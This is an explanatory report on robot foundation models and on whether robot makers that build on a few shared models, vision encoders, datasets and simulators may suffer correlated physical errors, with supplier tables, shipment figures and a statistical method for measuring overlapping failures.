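# Correlated physical errors when many robot makers build on a few shared foundation models

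## What robot foundation models are and what it means for their errors to coincide

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that a developer pretrains on broad data, such as web images and text, videos and recordings of many robots at work, and then adapts to control particular machines. This approach replaces the older practice of training a separate policy (the program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next) for each skill on each machine. Those policies were brittle, and a new camera, object or instruction could require substantial retraining, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The monograph treats reuse as the defining property of a foundation model, meaning that one pretrained model must give a useful starting point for many tasks or conditions. A model does not qualify just because it is large and takes spoken orders.

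Because a foundation model can be reused, a provider can train it and a robot maker can build it into the machines it sells. With a few providers, among them Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence, one model can end up in robots of several brands. If that model regularly misjudges where a glass mug is, every robot that runs it may do the same. Their errors would then be correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would by chance. How likely this is depends on which parts the robots share and what each robot maker changes.

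### From a camera image to a motor command

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. A well-documented example is the model in *OpenVLA* (2024), from Stanford University and several partners. Its developers published the training code and the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

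Suppose someone tells a one-armed robot to put the mug on the shelf. The camera takes a picture, and the software reduces it to 224 by 224 pixels. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, which the rest of the model works with. OpenVLA runs two encoders and joins their outputs. SigLIP contributes more about what the objects are, and DINOv2 contributes more about their position and shape. A small network called a projector then converts these numbers into the format in which a language model receives words.

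The next component is the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model to which developers attach the part that produces actions. OpenVLA's backbone is built around Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 processes the image patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence and predicts what comes next, as it would to continue a sentence. In OpenVLA it predicts seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it.

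A language model picks from a fixed vocabulary and cannot output a distance directly. The developers therefore split the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with bin labels. If forward shifts in the training data were mostly between minus two and plus two centimetres per step, each bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. The robot's software converts the predicted bins back into continuous commands and rescales them for the physical arm, a step that *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes in its experiments on a UR5 industrial arm. The arm's controller then drives the motors, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

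Most current VLAs generate movements with a separate network, usually called an action expert or action head, instead of using tokens from the language model's vocabulary. This network produces continuous movements several steps at a time. The one in *π\*0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, has 860 million parameters and outputs joint angles and gripper commands at 50 steps a second. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses the same basic design at a much larger scale, attaching a newly trained action head to a DeepSeek backbone with 552 billion parameters.

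The early stages matter most for shared errors. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and noted that neither has a dedicated component for matching words to objects in the scene. The backbone has to do this matching, so a flaw there directly affects the robot's movement. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a glass mug and the bare table behind it, even an excellent action expert will send the gripper to the wrong place.

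World action models, a second kind of robot foundation model, predict both the movements to make and how the scene will change. *RFM*, an overview from LG AI Research (Lee, 2026), gives the example of DreamZero, which starts from a pretrained video-generating model and predicts the next action together with the view that should result. The two kinds overlap, and both start with a large pretrained part that others may also use.

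### Pretraining, fine-tuning and embodiment

OpenVLA went through several rounds of training before any robot maker could download it. The developers of its three components, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2, trained them on data whose details they did not release. Another group combined the three into a vision-language model, using about a million further image and text samples. The OpenVLA team then trained that model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. A company that adopts OpenVLA inherits the effects of all this training, including those of any gaps in the data.

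The company then fine-tunes the pretrained model, which means training it further on the company's own data. Physical Intelligence uses the same two stages in-house. *π0* (2024) describes a base model that follows instructions and performs many tasks with rudimentary proficiency. A second round of training on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset makes it good at particular tasks, such as folding laundry. For the successor in *π0.5* (2025), the second round specialised the model for work in homes and added the action expert, which started from random weights. The developers kept web data in the training set at that stage so that the model would not lose its visual abilities.

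Fine-tuning can change a shared model a great deal or very little. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) froze the original weights of the vision-language model and trained only a small set of added parameters and the action head. Two robot makers who fine-tuned the same download this way would share the original backbone weights and differ only in what they added. The OpenVLA team, by contrast, found it had to retrain the vision encoder as well to get good control. To make the shared backbone more portable, *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) trains it with three different action heads at once, so that later users can attach whichever head suits their robot.

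A blind spot is a kind of situation in which a model fails reliably, usually because its training lacked it. A robot maker's product may still have the base model's blind spots after heavy fine-tuning, because training mainly corrects mistakes that show up in the training examples. If the maker's own recordings also contain no glass mugs, they will do little to correct the model's handling of glass mugs. A maker whose customers use glassware every day may fix the problem without ever having noticed it. Two products built on the same base model can therefore come to have different blind spots, and nobody can tell how different from the training recipe alone.

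They also differ in embodiment, the robot's body: its joints, grippers, cameras and their placement. *Physical AI* treats swapping a two-finger gripper for a many-fingered hand as a change of embodiment even when the arm stays the same, because the swap alters which grasps are possible. The monograph also warns that the same row of numbers can represent a shift of the hand on one robot and a set of joint positions on another. So the same flaw in the backbone may cause different movements on different robots, and a camera mounted lower or further to one side may never capture the view that triggers the flaw.

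### Error, failure and harm

Engineers use the words "error", "failure" and "harm" inconsistently, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. For robots, a simple distinction is enough. An error is a wrong output from the model, such as a command that sends the gripper three centimetres to the left of the mug. A failure is when the robot doesn't complete its task or exceeds a safety limit, such as when the mug never reaches the shelf or the arm pushes harder than it should. Harm is injury or damage.

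Many errors never become failures. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates this with a logic gate that should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, but has one input stuck at 0. Its output is wrong only when both inputs should be 1, and even then the system fails only if its decision depends on that output. A robot can also recover from an error, because it gets a new image several times a second and can steer back towards the mug. This probably helps more with stray errors than with blind spots, because a model that misjudges where a glass mug is in one image is likely to do the same in the next, which is almost identical.

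The software between the model and the motors may cap a command, slow it down or pass it through a safety filter. *Physical AI* holds that safety penalties during training cannot replace independent limits, collision detection, emergency stops and human takeover. Robot makers that buy the same model can still choose these protections separately, so an error their robots share may cause harm in only some of them. Given the same three-centimetre error, one brand's arm may stop at the first light contact while another's knocks a mug of hot tea off the table.

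Limits on force and speed catch movements that are too hard or too fast, but they miss a slow, gentle movement to the wrong place. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that a VLA may misidentify an object and then build a plausible but unsafe plan around it. They also imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. A robot could carry out either plan without exceeding a force limit. Errors of perception and understanding are therefore the most likely to get past these protections, and they are also the errors that a shared encoder or backbone would be expected to spread.

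### Equal rates, same situations, same moment

In a hypothetical test, two robots of different brands each try the same 100 scenes once. The scenes vary in whether the mugs are steel, glass or china, whether the shelves are tidy or crowded, and whether the light comes from the sun or a lamp. Each robot fails in 10 scenes. Comparing their success rates would show only that they fail equally often, but the number of scenes in which both fail could be anything from 0 to 10. If the failures are independent, that number is 1 on average, because the second robot fails in a tenth of all scenes and so, on average, in a tenth of the 10 where the first failed.

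The result of a single test can differ from that average. If each robot's ten failures were spread randomly across the scenes, the two robots would share no failures in about a third of tests and four or more in fewer than one test in a hundred.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a way to score this when they compared image classifiers with one another and with people. They count the items on which two systems agree, whether both are right or both are wrong, and then remove the agreement that chance would produce:

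κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because systems that rarely fail will agree most of the time anyway. The two independent robots would both succeed in 81 scenes and both fail in 1, so they would agree 82 per cent of the time even with no shared parts. With ten failures each, the possible results are as follows.

| Both fail | Only one fails | Neither fails | κ |
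|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 18 | 81 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 1 |

Every row contains the same 20 individual failures. Only their distribution over the scenes changes.

Even in the bottom row, the robots need not fail at the same moment. One may meet its glass mug in a hotel kitchen on Monday and the other in a flat on Thursday. If two robots each failed once a day at a random time, they would fail in the same minute about once in four years. Failures bunch in time only when something exposes many robots to the difficult situation at once, such as new packaging that reaches every shop in the same week or a faulty model update that several brands install overnight. Robots that all halt because they have lost a connection are a separate problem, since no model has produced a wrong output. Same-moment failures therefore arise from same-situation failures,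 which a test on fixed scenes can measure.

Such a test doesn't show whether two robots that fail in the same scene make the same wrong movement. One may close its gripper on air while the other sweeps the mug off the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they frequently give the same wrong answer. Whether two robots make the same wrong movement is worth recording separately, because it affects who gets hurt and whether one robot maker's fix will help another.

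A bigger difficulty is that overlap above 1 does not prove that a shared model is the cause, because some scenes are hard for any robot. Suppose 80 of the 100 scenes never cause a failure, while each robot fails in half of the other 20, independently of the other robot. Each robot still fails in 10 scenes on average, but they now fail together in an average of 5, even if they share no software. Geirhos and colleagues found something similar: the image classifiers they tested made strikingly consistent errors whatever their architecture, though all had learned from the same image collection. Reliability engineers face the same problem when they estimate the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its counterparts because of a shared cause.

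Two robots built on the same foundation model should therefore be compared with two that have unrelated models and similar failure rates, tested on the same scenes. For the related pair, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines the correlation between two models that different users have fine-tuned from one foundation model. The comparison shows whether sharing a model raises the overlap in failures across brands, and by how much. If unrelated models fail together in 5 of the 100 scenes and related ones in 6, the choice of provider hardly matters. If related models fail together in 9, buying a second brand that shares the first one's model gives a customer very little protection against the first brand's mistakes.

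## Who supplies the models: what companies have announced

A customer who wants two robot brands with unrelated models first has to find out whose model each brand runs. Most of the public evidence comes from company announcements, which use phrases such as "partnering with" and "building on" for very different arrangements.

A robot maker may run a provider's weights unchanged or fine-tune them first. Some makers use only the provider's simulator, a virtual world where they train their own policy before running it on a real robot. Others buy only the provider's chip, which can run anyone's model.

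NVIDIA sells or gives away GR00T, a family of robot foundation models; Cosmos, which generates simulated scenes and training data; Isaac, its simulation software; and Jetson, a line of small computers that robots carry. The entries below come mainly from an NVIDIA press release of 16 March 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), and Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). "Weights" alone means that the companies have announced that a robot maker uses the model but have not made clear whether the maker fine-tunes it.

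| Provider | Robot maker or user | What the provider supplies | Date | Stage | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Apptronik | Gemini Robotics models for Apollo humanoids | March 2025, July 2026 | research | weights |
| Google DeepMind | Boston Dynamics | Gemini Robotics models for the Atlas humanoid | January 2026 | research | weights, planned |
| Google DeepMind | Agile Robots | Gemini Robotics models for industrial robots and a humanoid | March 2026 | research | weights, with joint training |
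| NVIDIA | AgiBot, Humanoid, NEURA Robotics | GR00T N models, Cosmos, Isaac | March 2026 | adoption, stage unclear | weights and simulator |
| NVIDIA | LG Electronics, Noble Machines | GR00T N models | March 2026 | adoption, stage unclear | weights |
| NVIDIA | 1X, Agility, Agile Robots, Boston Dynamics, Figure, Hexagon Robotics, Mentee | Cosmos, Isaac | March 2026 | development | simulator |
| NVIDIA | ABB Robotics, FANUC, KUKA, YASKAWA | Isaac, Jetson | March 2026 | integration | simulator and chip |
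| NVIDIA | Medtronic | IGX Thor computer for surgical robots | March 2026 | exploration | chip |
| NVIDIA | Unitree | GR00T and Jetson Thor on a Unitree body | June 2026 | research | weights, in this design only |
| NVIDIA | Foxconn, Nexuni, Siemens | GR00T 2 | November 2026 | trials and first applications | weights |
| NVIDIA | MicroAGI | GR00T 2 | November 2026 | demonstration | fine-tunes |
| Physical Intelligence | Actor, Ultra, Weave | π models | October 2026 | robots at work, model service in beta | fine-tunes |
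| Physical Intelligence | Almond, Chef Robotics, Formic and others | π models | October 2026 | pilot | fine-tunes |
| Physical Intelligence | Robot.com | custom model for the R-noid | June 2026 | development | fine-tunes |
| Skild AI | ABB Robotics, Universal Robots | Skild's model | March 2026 | integration | weights |
| Skild AI | Foxconn | Skild's model for assembly robots | March 2026 | early commercial use | weights |

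### Google DeepMind: three partners and restricted access

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its work with Apptronik, an American humanoid maker, in March 2025, together with the first Gemini Robotics models. Gemini Robotics 2, a set of three models, followed on 30 July 2026. The main model is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid, including its legs, and a smaller VLA runs on the robot's own computer. The third, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a reasoning model that plans a task, passes each step to a VLA and checks whether the step is finished. In one demonstration Parada describes, the main VLA controls Apptronik's Apollo 2 as it picks up a watering can, walks to some shelves and puts the can in a bin. So Apptronik's robot runs DeepMind's weights, at least in demonstrations.

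Only early-access partners can get either VLA. In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) offered selected testers a kit for adapting the previous on-device model. Parada reports that the new version adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Two makers in the programme could therefore have the same base weights and add only a little training of their own.

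Anyone can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio, so a robot maker could use it for planning without announcing a partnership. Its planning errors could then appear in robots whose movements come from unrelated models. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* includes an example of planning and movement handled separately, in which ER 2 directs Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot through the robot's existing navigation and arm software.

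In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) described a joint research effort, due to begin within months, to integrate Gemini Robotics models with its new Atlas humanoid. The company said it wanted a partner to help it establish new kinds of VLA. If that work produces a model just for Atlas, Atlas may share less with Apollo than their common provider would suggest.

*Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid* (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026) reports that Agile Robots, a German maker of industrial robots, has installed over 20,000 "robotics solutions". That figure is the company's whole installed base, not a count of machines running Gemini. DeepMind calls the arrangement a research partnership. The two companies plan to feed data from working robots back into the models, within agreed rules on data. Correcting a mistake found in Agile's factory robots could then also benefit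 other partners, but a badly chosen batch of data could spread errors to them too.

According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the July announcement contained no deployment counts or independent test results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. For now, a blind spot in the DeepMind VLAs probably affects mostly test robots.

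### NVIDIA: models, simulators and chips in one list

NVIDIA's March release opens by listing thirteen companies that build on its technology. Only one of them, the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, is also among the five that the release later names as adopting GR00T N models. Figure and Agility are listed because they use Cosmos and Isaac. FANUC, ABB, YASKAWA and KUKA are connecting NVIDIA's simulation software to their own planning tools and putting Jetson modules into their controllers. Together, those four have installed more than two million robots. NVIDIA does not claim that all of those robots run one model. If they did, a single blind spot could matter across much of industry.

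Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots each have ties to both NVIDIA and DeepMind. A maker can work with both, testing its robot in NVIDIA's simulator and then running a DeepMind model on it. The DeepMind tie matters more for shared blind spots because only that tie involves model weights.

These grades are minimums. GR00T's weights are open, so a company that NVIDIA lists as a simulator user may also be trying the model. NVIDIA also says its Jetson Thor computer powers "these systems" but doesn't specify which companies' systems it means, and some of the simulator users probably buy that computer too.

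Two robot makers that both use GR00T may be using quite different models. In March NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7, the successor to N1.6, in early access with a commercial licence, which lets makers build it into products they sell. It also previewed a world action model called GR00T N2. On 9 November, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced GR00T 2, an open world action model built on Cosmos. A maker that adopted N1.7 in spring and one that starts with GR00T 2 in winter would share a supplier but use different types of model with different weights.

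Docca writes that, among early users of GR00T 2, Nexuni is testing it for handling laundry, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses and Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing. MicroAGI has trained it further, by trial and error in simulation, to swap Ethernet cables. NVIDIA reports that GR00T 2 succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task, and 95 per cent after five. If these results hold up, makers will have less reason to retrain the model heavily, and more of the original model may remain in each product.

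NVIDIA also has a reference humanoid, a design that others can build on. It combines GR00T software and a Jetson Thor computer with Unitree's H2 Plus body and Sharpa's hands, according to BGR's *Nvidia Partnered With A Chinese Company To Build A 'Physical AI' Humanoid*. The Stanford Robotics Center and ETH Zurich are among the institutions that have chosen it for research. The design links GR00T to one Unitree machine and doesn't show whether the thousands of other humanoids Unitree sells use GR00T.

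### Physical Intelligence: fine-tuning and control from the cloud

Physical Intelligence had already published some of its models, but users had to arrange their own computers to train and run them (中村, 2026, *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*). On 13 October 2026, the company opened a beta service that manages the computers for them. A robot maker uploads recordings of the task, fine-tunes a π model through the service, and connects its robot to the resulting model over the internet.

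The companies it names use robots for very different jobs. Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry and Ultra's pack orders in warehouses, 中村 reports. Actor's wheel loader in Utah fills a dump truck with no operator on board. Almond, one of about fifteen companies with early access to the service, spent four days improving a model that its two-armed robot uses to smooth the edges of metal parts.

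These companies may not be paying customers. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Physical Intelligence had no revenue in late October. A robot maker can earn money from a machine while the model inside it is still being tested.

Robot.com had put nearly 40 of its R-noid wheeled humanoids to work at about a dozen customers by June, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). At that point it was still developing a custom model for the R-noid with Physical Intelligence, one of several AI laboratories it works with, so the partnership doesn't show that all the deployed robots ran that model.

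Supplying models from the cloud also affects when failures happen. Physical Intelligence writes that it can rapidly update the models behind the service. It is unclear from the announcement whether an update also changes models that makers have already fine-tuned. If it does, a bad update could reach several brands at about the same time. A provider that hosts the models can also withdraw a bad version quickly and see which version each connected robot uses. When makers download the weights instead, nobody can see which version every robot uses.

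Models from different providers can share components. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A robot maker that picks Physical Intelligence over Google DeepMind may still get a component that Google trained.

### Makers with their own models, and Skild AI

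Several prominent humanoid makers train their own models. Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Tesla trains its own humanoid, Optimus, and Dina counts it among Physical Intelligence's rivals.

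Chinese makers also have their own models. AgiBot released GO-1 in 2025, and Galbot introduced GraspVLA the same year. AgiBot is also a named adopter of GR00T, but it is unclear from NVIDIA's release whether AgiBot uses the two models for different robots, combines them or only compares them.

Training a model in-house makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Figure uses NVIDIA's simulation tools, and a company can build "its own" model from someone else's open backbone. Still, on present evidence, a shared robot foundation model would be an unlikely explanation if Figure's and Apptronik's robots made the same mistake in the same scene.

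Skild AI gives robot makers another choice of provider. It said in September 2026 that its annual revenue run rate had passed $100 million, according to Dina, so it appears to be further along commercially than Physical Intelligence. Different brands could also come to share errors by using its model. Skild agreed in March to embed its software in robots from ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, and its model was to run robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, according to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*. Skild's chief executive said he wanted partners that already had hundreds of thousands of robots in use.

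Skild is also not fully separate from NVIDIA, which led its latest funding round with SoftBank. Skild generates training data with NVIDIA's Cosmos and checks its policies in NVIDIA's Isaac. This supplier relationship deserves more attention than the shareholding, because common training data might give two models the same blind spot and an investment can't.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

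Robot makers often download open models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. NVIDIA signed an agreement to buy the company on 2 September 2026 and confirmed it the next day. It would pay shareholders about $11.9 billion and spend up to $1 billion more to retain staff, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. NVIDIA was already the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. It has promised that developers can still upload and download what they like and use other companies' chips.

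NVIDIA has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two people who say the US Justice Department has been asking whether NVIDIA would gain control of a main channel through which AI reaches its users. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, NVIDIA still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree.

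Under the new ownership, one company would control a leading open robot model, widely used simulators, the chips and the site where many developers look for alternatives. This would not change the weights in any robot, but GR00T could become the model that makers try first, even if NVIDIA keeps its promises.

### How many robots run which weights

None of the announcements gives the number of robots that use each model. The closest substitute is the number of humanoids each maker ships. The figures below for the first half of 2026 come from the research firms IDC (reported in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*), Counterpoint (in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026) and Smart Analytics Global (in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026).

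| Research firm | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |

All three put AgiBot first, but IDC's total is almost a third higher than Smart Analytics Global's. Counts for 2025 differ even more. IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids (CGTN, 2026) and Omdia about 13,000 (Werner, *Omdia*). IDC ranked AgiBot ahead of Unitree that year with about 5,200 units, but Unitree then announced that it had shipped more than 5,500. The research firms may disagree about which wheeled or half-sized machines count as humanoids.

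*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) and *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) give different figures for China's share from the same IDC data. According to Yeniçağ, the higher figure is the share that Chinese companies made, and the lower figure is the share that Chinese customers bought. The higher figure is the relevant one for shared models, because the maker normally chooses the model.

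Together with the supply ties, these figures give a rough range for the share of new humanoids that use each supplier's models. Apptronik and Boston Dynamics are not yet shipping on a large scale, according to Yeniçağ, so DeepMind's models can be in only a small fraction of new humanoids. Of the five makers that NVIDIA named as adopters of GR00T, only AgiBot is in IDC's top ten. The tenth company, Figure, shipped a few dozen robots, so the other four adopters each shipped no more than that. If every AgiBot humanoid ran GR00T, the five adopters would account for roughly 35 per cent of shipments. If no AgiBot humanoid ran it, the share would be well under 1 per cent. Makers that downloaded GR00T without announcing it would add to either figure.

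Many of the robots may not run a foundation model. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts more than 60 per cent of shipments in entertainment, performance, data production and research, and a robot on a stage may only repeat a fixed routine. But Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70 per cent to industrial and commercial uses. Both figures can be right only if more than three in ten robots fit both descriptions, perhaps because one firm counts paid performances as commercial.

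Download counts also don't show how many makers or robots use a model. Docca reports that users downloaded NVIDIA's EgoHand, a model that reconstructs hand movements from video, over 40,000 times in two weeks. But one developer can download a model many times, and one maker can copy a single download onto thousands of robots. To know which brands share a model, a customer would need the name and version of the base model in each product, and would need to be told whenever the maker changes it.

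## What the models have in common: vision encoders, training data and simulators

Two competing companies can build differently named models around the same vision encoder, or train them on the same recordings or in the same simulator. A flaw in any of these could then appear in both companies' robots, so knowing the name and version of each base model would answer only part of the customer's question.

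Outsiders can learn far more about some models than others. The Allen Institute for AI released the weights, code and complete training data of its VLA, presented in *MolmoAct2* by Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026). The paper describes the data, training methods and weights of the leading commercial models as proprietary. In the table below, the π0.7 row comes from *π0.7* by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), and the Gemini row from a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025). SmolVLA is a small open VLA from Hugging Face.

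| Model | Vision encoder | Backbone | Robot data | Simulator and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | built around Llama 2 | Open X-Embodiment | — |
| π0 | SigLIP | PaliGemma | own recordings, Open X-Embodiment, BridgeData, DROID | — |
| π0.7 | Gemma 3's own, a form of SigLIP | Gemma 3 | recordings from many robots, failed attempts included | goal images from a generator based on BAGEL |
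| SmolVLA | SigLIP | SmolVLM2 | LeRobot community recordings | — |
| MolmoAct2 | — | Molmo2-ER | own two-arm recordings, filtered DROID and LeRobot recordings | images and video with labels from simulators, for the backbone |
| GR00T N1 | SigLIP 2 | Eagle 2 | own humanoid recordings, Open X-Embodiment, AgiBot's recordings | Isaac Sim, generated video |
| GR00T 2 | — | Cosmos | robot recordings and human video | — |
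| Gemini Robotics On-Device | unnamed | unnamed | 12 months of recordings from ALOHA 2 two-armed robots | tests in the Veo 2 video model |

A dash does not mean the developer keeps the part secret. DeepMind writes only that the Gemini model starts from "a powerful VLM backbone".

Five of the eight models contain a version of SigLIP, an encoder that Google researchers developed. *Physical AI* also names SigLIP and DINOv2 as the usual encoders, which a VLA normally inherits with its backbone. Changing the backbone may therefore not change the encoder. For example, *Look Before Acting* (2026) builds a robot model on Qwen3-VL, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba but uses SigLIP 2 as its encoder. The choice of backbones is also fairly narrow. When *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared the ones that open robot models commonly use, most came from the Qwen-VL, PaliGemma and Kosmos families.

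These encoders all derive from SigLIP, but their weights differ. SigLIP exists in two generations and several sizes, and backbone developers usually train it further. The π0.7 team also modified its encoder to condense several past camera frames into a fixed number of tokens. Two such encoders could still share a weakness that comes from SigLIP's training method.

### How matching pictures to captions can discard detail

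CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and SigLIP both learn from pictures with captions, mostly from the web. Training involves two networks. One turns each picture into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each caption. The training software then computes a similarity score for every picture with every caption in a batch of N pairs. If s(i, j) is the score of picture i with caption j, CLIP's loss for picture i is

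loss = −log( exp s(i, i) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, N)] )

The loss is close to zero when a picture's own caption scores far above the others. CLIP adds the same loss with pictures and captions swapped, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the total. SigLIP instead treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this caption belongs to this picture:

loss = log(1 + exp(−z · [s(i, j) + b]))

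Here z is 1 if the caption belongs to the picture and −1 if it doesn't, and b is an offset that the model learns. Both methods reward an encoder for telling captions apart.

Suppose a batch contains a photo of a mug with its handle on the left. Its caption is "a mug on a table", and the three other captions describe a dog, a bus and a pizza. If the right caption scores 10 and each wrong one scores 2, CLIP's loss for this photo is about 0.001. The encoder can reach that loss without recording which side the handle is on, and recording it would hardly lower the loss. A robot needs that detail to pick the mug up by its handle.

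Captions leave out a great deal. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this on COCO, a collection of photos with several captions each. One model scored how alike two photos were and another scored how alike their captions were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The captions of two photos of small birds on branches scored 0.97, while the photos scored −0.06. In about 2 per cent of all pairs, the two scores differed by more than 0.4. No later component can restore what a caption omits. For example, Gideoni and colleagues note that describing a picture as "green" doesn't specify the shade.

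Training on captions that omit a detail doesn't reward an encoder for keeping it, but the encoder may keep it anyway. Robot models also use the encoder's output for each patch of the picture, which contains more information about position than the single list of numbers that CLIP compares with a caption. So researchers have to test which details survive. The MMVP benchmark consists of "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are pictures that CLIP rates as nearly identical but other encoders easily tell apart. Some pairs differ in the direction an object faces, the number of objects or their positions.

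DINOv2 is trained without captions to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. This is presumably why OpenVLA, which uses both SigLIP and DINOv2, gets more information about position and shape from DINOv2. A second encoder trained differently can supply what SigLIP leaves out, but OpenVLA is the only model in the table listed with one.

### Thirty-seven models that differ only in their encoder

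Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the vision encoder matters by training 37 vision-language models that differed only in their encoder. All 37 used the LLaVA training recipe and encoders with the same architecture. Eleven of the encoders were standard ones, including CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. The other 26 were fine-tuned versions, including many that users had uploaded to Hugging Face for tasks such as detecting watermarks or reading chest X-rays.

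The team measured each encoder's alignment with the language model, that is, whether pictures that the encoder represents similarly have captions that the language model also represents similarly. They then gave all 37 models four tests that vision-language models often fail: matching pictures to captions with similar wording but different meanings, counting things in altered pictures (such as the legs of a three-legged chicken), solving simple geometric puzzles and telling CLIP-blind pairs apart. Models with better-aligned encoders tended to do better on all four. On two further tests, which depend more on reasoning, alignment made almost no difference.

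This is good evidence that an encoder can pass weaknesses on to the model built around it, since the language model and the recipe stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about shared errors, because the team compared how often the models failed, not whether they failed on the same pictures. As the hundred-scene example showed, two models with equal scores may have few failures in common. The 37 models are also not independent cases, because 26 of the encoders descend from the other eleven. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only a correlation, and that they have not shown that improving a given model's alignment would remove its failures.

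The study also doesn't show that robot makers should avoid encoders that learn from captions. Such training probably makes it easier to connect an encoder to a language model, even if the encoder captures less visual detail. An encoder that records the mug's handle perfectly is of little use to a robot if the backbone can't connect the encoder's output with the word "handle".

A second experiment in the same work shows how a gap in this connection arises. The team took an encoder that had learned to classify pictures without captions and connected it to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The encoder could already recognise objects such as zebras, and the language model could explain what they were. But when the team removed pictures of zebras, pizzas, umbrellas and other chosen objects from the data used to train the two parts to work together, the combined model named these objects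 in only 21.5 per cent of test pictures, compared with 87.3 per cent when trained on the full data.

Robot makers who inherit such a gap from a backbone wouldn't find it by testing the encoder and the language model separately. But the gap may be easy to repair. In an early run, the team's filter missed the spelling "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 captioned pictures that it left in were enough for the model to detect toothbrushes much more often.

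### Frozen and retrained encoders

A robot maker that keeps its vision encoder frozen, meaning that training doesn't change the encoder's weights, can still repair gaps in the link between the encoder and the language model. But it can't recover detail that the encoder discards, however much data it collects. Two brands that use the same frozen encoder get identical numbers for identical pictures, so they lose the same details.

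Developers differ in which parts of the model they train. SmolVLA's developers froze the whole backbone and trained only the action expert. The OpenVLA team retrained the encoder as well. MolmoAct2 falls between the two, judging by the training settings in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026). Each part has its own learning rate, which controls how large a correction each training step makes, and the encoder's peak rate is a tenth of the action expert's and half the language model's. After 300,000 steps of main training, only 1,000 more adapt the model to particular robot data. The encoder does change during those last steps, but probably not by much.

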